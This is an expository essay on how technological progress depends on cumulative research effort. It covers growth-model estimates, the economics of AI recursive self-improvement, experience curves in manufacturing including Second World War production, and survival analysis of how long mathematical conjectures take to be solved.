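With λ = 1, the integral is the cumulative effort between the two dates, R, so A^β rises in proportion to R. If the starting level is small enough to ignore, A = (βθR)^(1/β). Technology is then a power law in cumulative effort, and its logarithm is (1/β) log R plus a constant. Each doubling of R multiplies A by 2^(1/β).

If progress means percentage improvements, returns in the model are logarithmic for any β above zero. If progress means A itself, the marginal return is proportional to R^(1/β − 1), so it falls when β is above 1, stays constant when β is 1, and rises when β is below 1.

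The starting level drops out if the equation also held before t₀, back to when A was close to zero. The starting level is then the result of earlier effort, which R includes. But Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that few fields have followed the same law for that long.

Otherwise, the starting level matters until A^β has grown well beyond it. Suppose records begin when A^β is 1, and each 100 researcher-years add 1 to it. Doubling recorded effort from 100 to 200 researcher-years then raises A^β from 2 to 3, a factor of only 1.5, while doubling it from 1,700 to 3,400 raises A^β from 18 to 35, almost a full doubling. With the estimates of β below, A^β rose about 18-fold both for chips between 1971 and 2014 and for the US economy between 1948 and 2014. Ignoring the starting level is therefore reasonable at the end of those periods, but not in their first decade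 or so.

### Estimates of β

When λ = 1, research productivity equals θA^(−β), so it falls by about β percent for each 1 percent rise in A. Bloom and colleagues therefore estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which technology improved. For chips, productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while density rose by 35 percent a year, so β is 0.2. The last column of the table gives their estimates as gains per doubling of cumulative effort.

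| Case | β | Gain in A per doubling of cumulative effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 32-fold |
| US economy (TFP) | 3.1 | 25% |
| Cotton, narrow count of research | 2.5 | 32% |
| Wheat, broad and narrow counts | 3.7 and 6.8 | 21% and 11% |
| Soybeans, broad and narrow counts | 3.8 and 6.3 | 20% and 12% |
| Corn, broad and narrow counts | 4.5 and 7.2 | 17% and 10% |

The economy-wide figure is from the published 2020 version, as Erdil and colleagues report it. The 2017 working paper has a β of 3.4, which would make the gain per doubling 23 percent. The broad count for cotton gives a β of −0.9 because research productivity rose, so the formula for gains per doubling doesn't apply.

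Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chips have the lowest positive β in the table because their density rose so quickly. Sustaining that pace required rapidly growing research effort. In the wider economy, TFP grew by only about 1.5 percent a year, but that was enough to reduce research productivity by about 5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept increasing chip research because computers have so many uses that better chips were worth the rising cost.

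This comparison treats a doubling of chip density as equivalent to a doubling of the whole economy's productivity. Measuring chip progress by transistor width instead of the number of transistors per chip would make A the square root of density and raise β to 0.4. Measuring it by usefulness would raise β to 3.1, the same as for the economy, if each doubling of density made computers about 4.6 percent more useful. The low β shows that density responded strongly to research, but not that chip research did more good than other research.

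Measuring gains in percentages is easier to justify for TFP. If quality of life rises with the logarithm of consumption, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, and consumption keeps pace with TFP, then a given percentage gain in TFP improves quality of life by about the same amount at any starting level of TFP. Under Jones's equation, the benefits of research as a whole would then grow logarithmically with cumulative effort.

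The corn estimates show a problem with the method. On the broad count, dividing the growth rate of yields by the growth rate of effort implies a gain of more than 25 percent per doubling of effort, compared with 17 percent from the other method. The results differ because research productivity fell 12-fold while yearly effort rose only 5.3-fold.

According to the integrated equation, a 12-fold fall in productivity means that cumulative effort rose 12-fold. This requires all corn research before 1969 to equal about nine years of work at the 1969 level. If effort had always grown at its later rate, that earlier research would equal about 24 years of such work. Since corn breeding was already decades old, either 17 percent is too low or the equation describes corn poorly.

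### The whole economy and individual firms

Economy-wide research productivity fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the early twenty-first century, halving about every 13 years on average. It fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, but rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered faster than research effort grew.

The measure of effort is crude. It counts all investment in "intellectual property products", which include software, music, books and films as well as research. It also covers only the United States, although American firms use discoveries from other countries. If foreign research grew faster than American research, the true β would be higher.

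Economy-wide data are still useful because they answer an objection to the case studies. Research on chips or corn might become less productive while inventors keep creating new products to work on, much as electric power succeeded steam, so research productivity could fall for every product but stay constant for the economy as a whole. In the aggregate data, however, research productivity also fell.

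In the late 1990s, several economists argued instead that if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, research per product stays constant, and research productivity for each product might too. The aggregate decline would then only show that researchers were spread over more products. The case studies are evidence against this, but Bloom and colleagues chose cases with good data, and those cases may not be typical. So they also studied publicly traded US firms that reported research spending between 1980 and 2015.

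They used four measures of a firm's progress: growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. They averaged each over a decade, and their main sample excluded decades with negative growth.

| Sales growth of firms observed for | Number of firms | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decades | 1,712 | 2.0-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Three decades | 469 | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold |
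| Four decades | 149 | 13.7-fold | 40.3-fold |

Research productivity fell on average in every sample and by every measure, by 4.2 to 14.5 percent a year. Firms varied a great deal. Productivity rose in 22 percent of those observed for two decades, and it stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5 percent of firms. Excluding years of decline doesn't explain the result. When Bloom and colleagues kept firms with low or negative growth and counted that growth as 1 percent, the three-decade sample grew to 986 firms and productivity still fell 7.9-fold.

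Over three decades, the estimates of β are 1.1 for both sales and sales per worker, 0.9 for market value and 1.8 for employment. Taken literally, a β of 1.1 means that each doubling of a firm's cumulative research raises its sales by 88 percent. This is much larger than the 25 percent gain in TFP for the economy, but a firm can increase its sales by taking customers from a competitor, which adds little to overall technology.

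Causation could also run from sales to research. If a firm always spends 5 percent of its revenue on research, its research effort will grow almost as fast as its sales, even if the research is useless. Dividing one growth rate by the other would then give a β close to 1. Firms also tend to grow more slowly as they fill their markets. The firm data are therefore good evidence against constant research productivity, but weak evidence about the size of β.

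### Do extra researchers get in each other's way?

All these estimates assume that λ = 1. Erdil and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira that examine the two kinds of diminishing returns separately. The 2018 analysis found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows. The 2020 analysis found that returns diminish fairly strongly as research input at one time increases, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The weak effect of the stock seems hard to reconcile with a β of 3.1. The discrepancy may arise because many such studies count patents instead of measuring TFP.

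If λ is below 1, progress depends on how effort is spread over time as well as on its total, because the integral adds up I^λ instead of I. A given number of researcher-years achieves more when a small group does the work over a long period. When effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the model reduces to a single number, r = λ/β. Technology then grows r percent for each 1 percent growth in effort, and each doubling of effort multiplies A by 2^r.

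Erdil and colleagues estimated both parameters for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from about ten years of data. They defined A as the program's efficiency, so A doubles when Stockfish plays equally well with half the computation. For I, they used the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes. The best fit was β = 0.48 and λ = 0.39, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

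These figures give r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. If testing grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative tests raises efficiency by about 77 percent. That is worth about 80 points in the Elo system for rating chess players, so playing strength rises logarithmically with effort. But the effect of a doubling depends on how quickly the effort arrives. If the number of daily tests stays constant and the total doubles because the project continues for longer, the same estimates imply that efficiency rises more than fourfold.

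Chess also shows the risk of a simpler method, which estimates r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The simpler method works when growth has been steady for a long time, but Stockfish's records begin in 2013, so cumulative effort probably grew much faster than daily effort for most of the period.

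The chess estimate is better supported than most. A model in which testing affects progress fits significantly better than one in which it doesn't (p = 0.004). By contrast, when Erdil and colleagues refitted the US productivity data, they estimated r at about 0.25 but couldn't separate λ from β. However, chess volunteers may test more when they expect improvements, and Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this. The standard error for chess is also large enough that r could be slightly above 1.

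Their estimates for other software are much less certain. For each of four fields, they had only an approximate doubling time for efficiency and a yearly count of people who published on the subject. They combined these with deliberately vague prior assumptions.

| Field | Period | Doubling time of efficiency | r, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
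| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions are compatible) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The high estimate for SAT solvers depends on an especially rough figure. A study found that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues used the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The intervals also assume that the number of authors is the right measure of effort. In computer vision, for example, researchers also had more computing power for their experiments, so attributing all the progress to the number of authors would make r too high.

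### Why does it matter whether r exceeds 1?

In most fields, nothing special happens when r passes 1. An r of 1.1 means slightly larger gains per doubling than an r of 0.9. Research on AI software could be different, because the software may be able to do the research.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Research input then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as the software improves, even without more people or hardware. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, for example, a tenfold improvement in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by about 1.6. With β = 1.25, the same improvement cuts the growth rate by almost half.

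Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend this to the present situation, in which AI does only part of the research. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- r, the return to research;
- the percentage rise in effective research effort for each 1 percent rise in AI capabilities;
- the percentage rise in capabilities for each 1 percent rise in the efficiency of AI software.

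They estimate r at about 1. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had been falling by a factor of three each year, while research staff and computing capacity had each been growing by roughly a factor of three, so each doubling of effort went with a doubling of efficiency.

This is the growth-rate shortcut that failed for Stockfish. Cunningham and colleagues defend it by arguing that AI software has improved at a fairly steady rate, but the rate is disputed, and the estimates they cite range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of developing a model. If effort grew threefold a year, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

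To estimate the third number, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training computation, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. With r = 1, acceleration would sustain itself if a 4.5-point gain doubled effective research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

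The evidence on the second number is the weakest. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. This is below the 15 percent threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself. They add that the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the benefit per point has been increasing.

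That conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and the reported 9 percent would be enough. If r were 0.4, the threshold would be nearly 40 percent. Two of the economists behind the paper, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calibration as "very loose" in a 2026 note for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of better AI on the rate of software progress.

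Historical estimates of r could also be too high for a world where only software improves. AI companies bought far more computing power while they were hiring researchers, and some software improvements may help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better software has no effect beyond a certain point until the company also trains on more hardware. Researchers with a fixed stock of computers would then run out of useful improvements, even if r had been above 1 in the past. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

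There may also be limits that a power law leaves out. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, researchers can at most double that part of its efficiency, however much effort they put in. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect economic growth, combines semi-endogenous growth in hardware and software with a limit on hardware efficiency that users can adjust. Returns near such a limit would follow a bounded curve, even if a power law had fitted all the earlier data.

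## Do falling production costs show the same pattern?

Few fields keep good records of their research effort, but manufacturers usually know how many units they have made. If people learn by producing, production records offer another way to find out how progress depends on cumulative effort. The idea goes back to Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer who began studying costs in 1922 and published his results in 1936. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), Wright proposed that each doubling of the number of aeroplanes built reduces the average labour per aeroplane by a constant proportion. Economists now call this pattern an experience curve.

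The usual formula is cost = c x^(−w), where x is the number of units made so far, c is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how fast costs fall. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Wright found that costs fell by about 20 percent per doubling, so 2^(−w) is about 0.8 and w is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 10,000 hours of labour, the second takes 8,000, the fourth 6,400 and the hundredth about 2,270. Halving the labour per aeroplane requires making about 8.6 times as many.

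As with chip density, a power law makes progress logarithmic if measured in percentages. Progress measured in hours saved per aeroplane slows faster than that, since the first doubling saves 2,000 hours and the second only 1,600.

But every later aeroplane benefits from the saving, which changes the value of experience. One more unit reduces the cost of each later unit by about w × cost/x. If production has always grown at a steady rate g, next year's output is about gx, so the total saving next year is about wg × cost. This total falls only as fast as the cost, without the extra factor of 1/x, because the number of units that benefit grows in proportion to x.

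Wright had little data. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40. With so few, Wright could hardly have measured monthly output, so he may have used the running total of aeroplanes built for convenience rather than because he thought it mattered more. Wright also thought that the curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aeroplane, which is inconsistent with a single power law.

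### How much do learning rates vary?

The learning rate is the percentage fall in cost per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−w). Engineers still use it to estimate the cost of products that nobody has yet made in quantity. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to magnets and other parts of fusion power plants.

Production costs have fallen less consistently than the Boston Consulting Group claimed in 1968. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) reports the group's claim that costs fell "consistently around 20-30%" with each doubling of cumulative output and would keep falling without limit. Colasuonno describes a 1952 study that found an average fall of 24.6 percent for assembly work but only 12.9 percent for machining, where the speed of the machine presumably matters more than the skill of the worker. *How predictable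 is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that the costs of 53 technologies tended to fall exponentially over time, but at rates that depended on the technology.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. It also gives a doubling time of about three years for solar production. Together these figures imply a learning rate of about 28 percent, but because the costs are rounded to whole cents, the rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 35 percent.

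Differences between learning rates create a problem for the formula. Harold Asher, who studied aircraft costs in the 1950s, pointed out that if the total cost follows a power law, the costs of the component operations must all fall at the same rate. Suppose assembly and machining each make up half of a product's cost and fall at the rates found in the 1952 study. The first doubling of production cuts the total by 19 percent. After ten doublings, machining makes up about four-fifths of the remaining cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only 15 percent. Progress is then slower than logarithmic even in percentages. However, ten doublings is a thousandfold increase in production, and few records are long enough to show such a gradual change.

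Experience with earlier products also affects cost. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute proposed replacing x with x + B, where B is the number of units the earlier experience is equivalent to. If B is 100 and w is 0.32, going from 100 to 200 recorded units cuts the cost by only 12 percent, because total experience rises from 200 to 300. B presents the same difficulty as the unknown starting level in the growth models. According to Colasuonno, the institute later gave up the formula because B was too hard to estimate.

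### Deriving the curve from logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt argues that the experience curve follows from logarithmic returns under two assumptions. First, the effort people put into learning to produce more efficiently is proportional to production. Second, the effects of independent breakthroughs multiply, so two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter.

If returns are logarithmic, the first assumption implies that each doubling of production brings the same number of breakthroughs. The second implies that this number of breakthroughs always reduces the cost by the same percentage. For example, if each doubling produces two breakthroughs and each cuts the cost by 10 percent, the cost falls by 19 percent per doubling.

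The first assumption affects the rate more than the shape. Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on finding improvements, and its prices fall in line with its costs. Learning effort per unit then falls as the product gets cheaper, so with w = 0.32, cumulative effort grows as x^0.68. Costs still follow a power law, but each doubling of effort cuts them by 28 percent, compared with 20 percent for each doubling of production. Treating production as effort would therefore underestimate the return to effort.

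The second assumption holds for some changes, such as making every worker faster, but not for all. Eliminating a coat of paint, for example, saves the price of the paint no matter how cheap the rest of the product has become.

Cotton-Barratt also suggests that Moore's law is an experience curve, given exponential growth in semiconductor production. Steady progress in chips and the rising cost of new drugs would then have the same explanation. This explanation is consistent with the rise in chip research effort described earlier, but the two assumptions would need separate evidence in each industry.

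### Searching for cheaper designs

A power law can also arise without the assumption that breakthroughs multiply. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* explains it by random search among a fixed set of possible techniques, much like Kortum's model of research. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extends this explanation to products with many interacting parts.

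In their model, a product has n components, and its cost is the sum of the component costs. Each attempt at innovation starts with a component chosen at random. Changing it also affects d − 1 others, so all d components get new random costs. The manufacturer keeps the change only if the combined cost of those d components falls.

With one component and costs drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that an attempt succeeds equals the current cost. A success halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, but at 0.05 only one in twenty does. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last, and the average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t).

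Interactions make success rarer, because a change that improves one component may make others worse. In general, the cost eventually falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how rare very cheap versions of a single component are. Under the even distribution γ is 1, so the learning rate per doubling of attempts depends only on d:

| Components affected by each change (d) | Exponent | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
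|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7% |

The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent, although a product with more of them takes longer to reach its long-run rate. In real products, some components interact with many others and some with few. The components that are hardest to improve eventually account for most of the cost and determine the long-run rate, as machining did in the example above. If a single component is the bottleneck, costs barely change for long periods and then drop suddenly when someone improves it.

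This is mathematically the Jones growth equation with technology defined as 1/cost, λ = 1 and β = γd. A 20 percent learning rate corresponds to a β of 3.1, the same value that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. The match is probably a coincidence, since the learning rate relates costs to units made, while their estimate relates productivity to research.

Engineers can count interactions without looking at costs, so they could in principle use the model to predict a product's learning rate from its design. However, McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that d depends on how finely the engineers divide the product. Treating a car's electrical system as one component gives a different value of d from treating each wire as a component.

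The model also assumes that costs can approach zero. If raw materials set a minimum, the curve must flatten. Early studies of aircraft reached different conclusions about whether this happened. Colasuonno reports that a Boeing study predicted costs would level off, while the economist Armen Alchian found no sign of this in his data but couldn't rule it out at much higher output. The model can explain an experience curve only if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production, which is essentially Cotton-Barratt's first assumption.

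### Can the curve appear if production causes nothing?

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that an experience curve can arise from two unrelated trends. Suppose cost falls exponentially over time, as e^(−at), while cumulative production x grows as e^(gt). Eliminating t gives a cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's formula with w = a/g.

For example, cheaper imported parts might cut a product's cost by 7 percent a year while rising incomes increase its sales by 22 percent a year (both continuous rates). The data would show w = 0.32 and a learning rate of 20 percent, even if nobody in the factory learned anything. If sales grew by 35 percent a year instead, the apparent learning rate would drop to 13 percent, even though costs were falling just as fast.

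Falling costs may also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus included this effect in a simple model. Suppose costs fall by 5 percent a year regardless of production, demand would grow by 5 percent a year at constant prices, and each 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1.5 percent. Production then grows by 12.5 percent a year, so w appears to be 5/12.5 = 0.4, a learning rate of 24 percent, even though experience has no effect on cost.

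Even if increased production does reduce costs, learning need not be the reason. Thompson notes that Wright offered three explanations for his results and never called them a learning curve. Only one of the three clearly involves learning by the organisation. The others could equally be economies of scale, such as spreading the cost of setting up machines over more aeroplanes. Cumulative and current output usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which one reduces costs.

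### The forecasting contest

Nagy and colleagues tested whether cumulative production predicts costs better than time does. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products such as beer. They fitted each proposed law to the data before a given date, used it to predict later costs, and repeated this for every possible date.

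Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but an exponential decline over time (a generalised Moore's law) was almost as good. Sahal's argument explains why the two were so close, since cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for nearly every technology and the measured values of w were close to a/g. Predictability also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

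Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better, and this is limited evidence about what causes them to fall, for two reasons. The law predicts the cost at a given level of cumulative production, so a forecaster would also have to predict production, which adds another source of error. And production may merely correlate with whatever reduces costs.

A third law, which uses only yearly production, was significantly worse at short-range forecasts. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that learning matters in addition to economies of scale. But the law wasn't much worse, so scale probably matters as well.

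Lafond and colleagues, who compared yearly and cumulative production for 51 products, also found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so more data of the same kind would add little. A case where production departed sharply from exponential growth would help tell them apart, because only Wright's law predicts that costs would fall faster when production speeds up and more slowly when it slows down.

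### American production in the Second World War

During the war, factories expanded quickly, then slowed or stopped as military needs changed. The armed forces bought weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen, so falling prices were unlikely to have caused the increase in production. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used these conditions to separate the effect of experience on costs from a steady decline over time.

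Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Economies of scale would have made the labour per car rise as monthly production dropped, but it kept falling, and followed an approximately straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how costs changed with experience, first without a time trend and then with one. The table shows their estimates converted into learning rates. The last two columns split the average fall in cost into the part attributed to the time trend and the remainder, which is attributed to experience.

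| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, with time trend | Share due to time trend | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs, 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% | 46% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the earlier conclusion that experience and outside progress contributed about equally. If this is right, production reduces costs, but a simple experience curve can overstate the effect considerably. For the 523 products, adding the time trend reduced the learning rate by almost half.

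The labour data give the strongest result, but they come mostly from aircraft and leave out machinery. Factories installed a lot of new equipment during the war, and a study of Liberty cargo ships found that this equipment explained much of the apparent learning. The contract prices are weaker evidence. The effect of experience was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level when the time trend was included, and it disappeared when each branch had its own trend.

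All three results also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war. For aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed that earlier experience equaled a fifth of wartime production, because American factories had made about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other plausible assumptions often raised the share due to time, but not above about 70 percent.

Production of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's factory is a counterexample to the armoured car case. Mishina reports that labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. A simple experience curve with a learning rate of 27.9 percent fits the data well. But when Boeing cut production, labour per airframe rose again, to 21,357 hours in December 1944, even though cumulative production was still increasing. Mishina rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings.

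One factory is not enough to settle the question, and Lafond and colleagues found that the result didn't generalise to their larger dataset. Boeing had also begun converting the plant to make a different bomber in April 1944, so disruption could explain some of the rise. Still, the case shows that a good fit during growth doesn't guarantee that the curve will hold when growth stops.

### Can production stand for research effort?

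Cumulative production is a reasonable measure of practice. A worker who has assembled 1,000 aeroplanes has had more chances to find a faster method than one who has assembled 100. But it measures research only if companies do more research on the products they make in greater numbers. There is some evidence that they do. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of a chemical manufacturer in which costs tracked experience most closely for the products that had their own research projects. Deliberate research could therefore explain part of what looks like learning from production.

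The wartime estimates can't separate the effect of research from that of production experience, because Lafond and colleagues had no monthly research data for individual products. If research lowered costs, they expect that including it would probably have reduced the estimated effects of both experience and time. But much wartime research aimed to improve weapons rather than make them cheaper.

Wright studied improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) emphasises, whereas researchers often try to replace the design. *Metaprogress functions* (Sahal, 1984) treats developing new techniques as a separate learning process from using existing ones. Unit cost can also be a misleading measure of research progress. A study of Indian companies found that unit costs tended to rise with experience in research-intensive sectors,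 possibly because research had improved product quality.

Cumulative production doesn't count the research done before a product goes on sale. Lafond and colleagues cite Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee, who found significant technical progress during that period, when production is close to zero. A research field with no product yet therefore has no experience curve, even if its researchers have learned a lot.

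Even where research lowers costs, a learning rate for production can't be used as a learning rate for research. Suppose a product's cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of production, production grows by 31.5 percent a year, as it did for solar panels, and research effort grows by 7 percent a year (both as continuous rates). Production then doubles 4.5 times (31.5/7) each time research effort doubles, and cost falls by 63 percent. Returns to research would still be logarithmic in percentage terms, but only because both quantities grew exponentially, and the calculation would give the same figure even if research had contributed nothing.

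## What does the time taken to solve mathematical conjectures reveal about difficulty?

Cotton-Barratt's model produces logarithmic returns only if each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about as many problems as the next. Mathematics is one of the few fields with records that bear on this assumption. A conjecture is a precise statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. We can measure how long one took to solve from the dates when it was stated and settled, without judging how important the result was.

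The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, has fairly clear start and end dates. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the help of the AI model Claude. Two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a month later the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, so the end date is open to some dispute. A delay of a year or two hardly matters over 167 years. The larger problem is that the model concerns effort, and these dates only show how many years passed.

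### Forecasts from dates

In December 2010, *New Scientist* magazine used such dates to forecast when someone would solve the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) reports that the magazine looked at how long 18 solved problems had taken and put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50 percent. No one solved it by then, but at those odds this is only weak evidence against the method.

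Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Suppose mathematicians stated ten conjectures a century ago, solved five of them after an average of 40 years, and have still not solved the other five. Counting only the solved conjectures gives an average of 40 years, but the average for all ten is at least 70.

Bergal avoids this error in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal used a Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that includes each open conjecture up to its present age. If 100 conjectures reach age 50 unsolved and mathematicians solve one in the next year, the estimated share still open falls by 1 percent at that age. Multiplying the fractions left open each year gives a survival curve, the share of conjectures still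 open after any number of years. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fitted the curve closely, which corresponds to a 0.6 percent chance of a solution each year, regardless of the conjecture's age.

Bergal lists several biases, some of which would have opposite effects. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone solved it, which would make solutions look too common, but especially hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make solutions look too rare. The later part of the curve also depends on few data points.

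Hisano and Sornette could date 144 conjectures in an earlier version of Wikipedia's list, and mathematicians had solved 60 of them by January 2012. They found that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population, which they used as a rough proxy for the number of mathematicians. At that rate, half of all conjectures are less than 35 years old, so most recorded solutions must have come quickly even if the typical conjecture takes centuries to solve. The growth in new conjectures therefore largely determines the distribution of recorded solution times and obscures the underlying distribution that Hisano and Sornette wanted to measure.

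The list is also incomplete. It has too few conjectures of intermediate age compared with very old ones, probably because conjectures solved within a few decades seldom become famous. When Hisano and Sornette excluded values under 20 years, the ages of the open conjectures and the solution times of the solved ones had nearly the same distribution, as they would if a conjecture had a constant chance of being solved each year. Their best estimate of that chance was 1 percent, which gives a half-life of 69 years, but lognormal and other distributions fitted the data about as well.

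That estimate depends on how complete the list is. If the number of conjectures grows at a rate a and mathematicians solve a share h of the open ones each year, the ratio of solved to open conjectures settles at h/a. After the cut, the list had 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, so if a is 2 percent, h is about 42/80 of that, or 1.05 percent. If Wikipedia's editors had missed half the solved conjectures but none of the open ones, the true h would be twice as high. Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data can't support a meaningful estimate.

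They nevertheless gave a best guess of 41 percent that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, and 41 percent matches the chance of solving a problem within 53 years at 1 percent a year. But the problem was known to be still open in 2012. If the yearly chance is constant, the 41 years without a solution don't affect the chance of one in the remaining 12, which was only about 11 percent. If the yearly chance grows by 2 percent a year, that figure rises to 13 percent.

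### Why a constant chance per year can mislead

If the yearly chance of solving a conjecture stays constant while more mathematicians work on it every year, each mathematician's chance of success falls. A conjecture's age could therefore be evidence of its difficulty, although the constant yearly chance alone seems to imply that it isn't.

Suppose that a conjecture takes D units of effort to settle, and that difficulties follow a Pareto distribution, so that the share of conjectures with D above x is (m/x)ᵏ. Here m is the smallest difficulty, and k is the exponent, unrelated to the k in the logarithmic formula. Suppose also that cumulative effort on each conjecture is R = me^(gt), where t is the time in years since someone stated it. The share still open is then

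S(t) = (m/R)ᵏ = e^(−kgt).

This distribution is exactly exponential, with a constant chance kg of a solution each year. The chance per unit of effort is k/R, which halves whenever cumulative effort R doubles. If it had been constant instead, 2 percent annual growth in effort would have doubled the yearly chance every 35 years.

If effort grows by 2 percent a year (g) and the half-life is Bergal's 117 years, k is about 0.3. Effort then grows roughly tenfold in 117 years, so each tenfold increase settles half of the remaining conjectures. The result depends heavily on g, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that the number of mathematicians has grown faster than the population. For comparison, the number of scientific papers has grown by 5 percent a year or more.

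| Yearly growth in effort | k, at Bergal's rate | Rise in effort that halves the open share | k, at Hisano and Sornette's rate | Rise in effort that halves the open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 3-fold | 1.0 | 2-fold |
| 2% | 0.30 | 10-fold | 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 5% | 0.12 | 350-fold | 0.2 | 32-fold |

At k = 0.3, each order of magnitude of difficulty contains half as many conjectures as the one below it, so progress on a fixed list would level off faster than a logarithm. At k = 0.12, each order of magnitude contains three-quarters as many, which is closer to Cotton-Barratt's even spread.

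The derivation assumes that earlier work in the field counts towards a new conjecture. If only work done after the conjecture was stated counts, cumulative effort starts from zero and grows very quickly at first. With g at 2 percent, the yearly chance of a solution would be 5.5 times its long-run value after ten years and 1.6 times after 50. This early peak couldn't show up in Wikipedia's list, which leaves out so many of the conjectures that were solved quickly.

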